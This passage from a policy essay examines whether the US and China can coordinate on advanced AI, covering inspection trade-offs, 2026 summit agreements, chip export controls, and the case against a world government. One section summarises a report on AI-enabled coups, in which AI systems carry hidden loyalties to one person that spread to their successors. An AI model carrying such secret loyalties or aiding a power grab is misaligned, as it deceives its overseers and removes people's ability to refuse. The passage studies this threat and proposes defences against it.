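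Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is severe here, because a list of data centres complete enough for inspectors is also a target list for a rival considering sabotage. The greatest obstacle may be *G*, the potential gain from cheating. The belief that superintelligence will bring lasting dominance drives countries to race and also makes it harder for them to agree to stop. A government that holds this belief will assume that *G* is enormous for its rival too, and will want near-perfect inspections. If Fearon is right that AI cannot overcome nuclear deterrence, *G* is smaller, and imperfect inspections might be enough.

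### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the first two meetings produced new bodies for trade and investment, a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods, a trade truce until 10 January 2027 and a promise to communicate better about AI risks.

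The AI agreement dates from Xi's state visit to Washington in September. It created a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, alongside the channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese statement still refers to an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

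Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, which journalists have compared to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that nearly two months later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Unlike the Cold War hotline, which leaders used when they were already in a crisis, an AI channel needs a definition of an incident, because a company may be the first to notice the problem and has to know whether to report it.

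The two leaders also describe the purpose of the talks differently. According to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026), Trump wrote before the September summit that he would discuss superintelligence but would like to "leave it exactly where it is", while Xi stressed that humans must keep control of AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules and Xi again urged coordination on safety. Xi gives up little by taking this position, because China is behind in AI and would lose less than the United States from a limit on the leading country.

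BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) says the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen on minimum safety measures and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Their one specific commitment concerns military AI, and it is unclear. Treasury Secretary Bessent said both that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", AsiaOne reports. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. In 2024 Xi and Joe Biden had agreed only on human control of nuclear weapons, which is much narrower but clearer.

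#### Chip controls

The United States has meanwhile kept tightening its limits on the chips China can use. Chinese companies had been getting around export controls by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. A new rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It requires licences for advanced chips in any data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources cited in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double, to a year or more, if it can no longer rent any computing power abroad.

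Bessent sees no conflict between the controls and the talks. He told CNBC that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. China wants the controls loosened. *Trump lays out the pomp for Xi* (Madhani, Tang and Price, 2026) quotes Xi's wish for "a race of catching up with one another" rather than a wrestling match with a winner and a loser.

Chip controls could help a future agreement by slowing China and keeping most advanced chips in a supply chain that the United States and its allies can monitor. They also give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain. Bessent says that China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it is allowed to buy, because it is trying to make its own, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. If it succeeds, nobody outside China will be able to count its chips without its help. The controls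 are therefore most useful for arms control if the two governments negotiate while the controls still work, but the United States has not offered to relax them in exchange for limits on AI.

### The case for staying divided

Even if rivals could unite, they might regret it. Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restrict technology, change people's motives, police far more effectively, and strengthen global governance. He expects only limited help from the first two, which leaves policing to deal with small groups and global governance to deal with states.

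Bostrom illustrates the policing with what he calls a high-tech panopticon, in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones that are always on. Computers analyse the recordings, and when they detect something suspicious, an official looks at the feed and decides whether to intervene. He thinks the falling cost of cameras and computing may soon make such a system affordable.

Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance on this scale could help a despotic government crush all opposition. Building the system and leaving it switched off would be dangerous too, because a later government could switch it on. He also warns that a world government would lose the benefits of competition and variety among states, and that it would be a single point of failure. If a terrible ideology or a selfish faction captured it, nobody outside could show that there was a better way to live. He treats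 the vulnerable world hypothesis as one reason for these measures, and a stronger one the more likely the hypothesis is, but he leaves open whether it outweighs the reasons against them.

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He lowered the chance to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one country remained. He argued that totalitarian governments have tended to weaken when their leaders and subjects could compare them with richer and freer countries abroad.

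Taken at face value, these guesses suggest that a world state would do more harm than good. Ord thought that guaranteed peace between the great powers would reduce existential risk by about 1.7 percentage points over a century. The two figures cover different periods, but the gap between them is large. The reduction Ord describes also requires only peace between the great powers, which independent states could achieve without a common government.

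Deudney reaches a similar conclusion from political theory. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he argues that people need protection both from anarchy, where nobody can stop an attacker, and from hierarchy, where nobody can stop the ruler. He proposes that states restrain one another, as the American states did under their early constitution, when the federal government was weak and citizens' militias held much of the country's armed force. But that union ended in civil war, and a world state could break apart in the same way, with its factions fighting over the weapons.

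#### Power without helpers

AI could make a captured government much harder to remove. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, points out that anyone seizing power has always needed many people to cooperate, and those people could refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed after an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament. Soldiers and officials would have much less chance to refuse if AI systems did their work.

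Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a person or small group might use AI to seize power. The head of a state or company could deploy AI systems loyal to that one person. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone, and these loyalties might spread as the systems helped to train their successors. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan strategy or carry out cyberattacks. They recommend training AI to obey the law, having outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems.

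A coup is a danger in both a united and a divided world. If one happened in one of several great powers, the others could resist it provided that their own AI was good enough, whereas nobody would be left to resist a coup in a world state. But rivalry makes a coup within a great power more likely, because governments in a race have reasons to move AI work into a few secret projects and to remove checks that slow it down. A world with two AI powers and 190 countries that depend on them also has few of the benefits of many independent states.

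#### Mistakes, experiments and defences

Independent states can also correct each other's errors, because one ruler may adopt a good idea that another has rejected. In a standard example, Christopher Columbus found a sponsor in Spain after Portugal turned him down, while China's great ocean voyages of the early fifteenth century ended when a single court lost interest.

In a divided world, one state is enough for an idea to be tried, whether the idea is good or bad. When it is bad, this problem is called the unilateralist's curse. Division is therefore an advantage for policies such as taxes or school systems, which a state can abandon if they fail, but a disadvantage for an engineered pathogen or an AI system that escapes control.

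Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks technology can reduce this disadvantage. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposes "d/acc", in which the d stands for defensive, decentralised or differential, and "acc" for acceleration. Inventors would concentrate on tools that protect people without giving anyone power over them. His examples include air filters and wastewater monitoring against disease, and software mathematically proved to be free of certain flaws. He argues that easily defended places, such as mountainous Switzerland, have tended to allow freer and more decentralised societies.

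Buterin also polled his social media followers on who should control advanced AI. In all nine polls, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly by any one group, whether a company, a government or an international body. Followers of a cryptocurrency founder are likely to distrust central authority more than most people, but the polls suggest that a single world project would have trouble winning consent.

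His programme is attractive because any country can begin it alone, and cleaner air in one country does not threaten another. But refitting the world's buildings takes decades, while a dangerous capability may spread within months of its discovery. Defences also do little about an AI system that is far more capable than the people defending themselves. Buterin acknowledged some of this in *d/acc: one year later* (2025), where he considered giving the world a way to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI machines would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permit every week. The permit would cover either all the machines or none, so the signatories could not switch off only one country's.

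### What the middle options ask of rivals

Arrangements between the present rivalry and a world state would require different amounts of trust. Narrow agreements to prevent outcomes that nobody wants require the least. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, in University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), argue that the United States can benefit from such agreements without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down. Both countries want to contain an AI-driven cyberattack before it spreads through software they both use. Screening DNA orders and sharing locks against unauthorised use belong to the same category.

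Such agreements require some honesty. Zhang and Du point out that a company that reports a failure helps everyone else but bears the burden itself, and may reveal a weakness to attackers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests starting with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. An agreement like this can survive with weak monitoring because there is little to gain by cheating, but for the same reason it barely affects the race.

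Mutual verification could affect the race, but governments would have to let foreigners learn where their data centres are and something of what happens inside. Countries could do some of the preparation without a treaty by developing tamper-proof chips and testing inspection methods on their own companies, much as American and Soviet scientists worked on earthquake sensors long before their governments agreed to ban most nuclear tests. An agreement would also require the leading side to limit its lead and the other to accept staying behind. China's refusal to discuss nuclear cuts with the United States and Russia shows how hard it is to get the weaker side to agree. Both sides might accept a temporary pause more readily than an agreement that fixed their ranking permanently.

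Joint projects would require the most of states. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international body that alone could develop the most advanced AI, while member states banned such work everywhere else. This resembles the Acheson–Lilienthal scheme and has the same advantage. Any large private project would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to judge its purpose.

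Rivals considering a joint AI project would also have to settle who gives up what first. Examples of lasting cooperation between rivals offer only limited encouragement. The United States and Russia have kept running the International Space Station together through the war in Ukraine, but neither could use it to defeat the other. A joint AI project would hold the most powerful technology in the world, and whoever controlled the project could become the single ruler that Caplan and Deudney fear. Its members could reduce that danger by dividing the hardware among several countries and requiring all of them to approve each major use. Any member could then block a use that the others considered urgent, and Baruch refused to accept such a veto in 1946.
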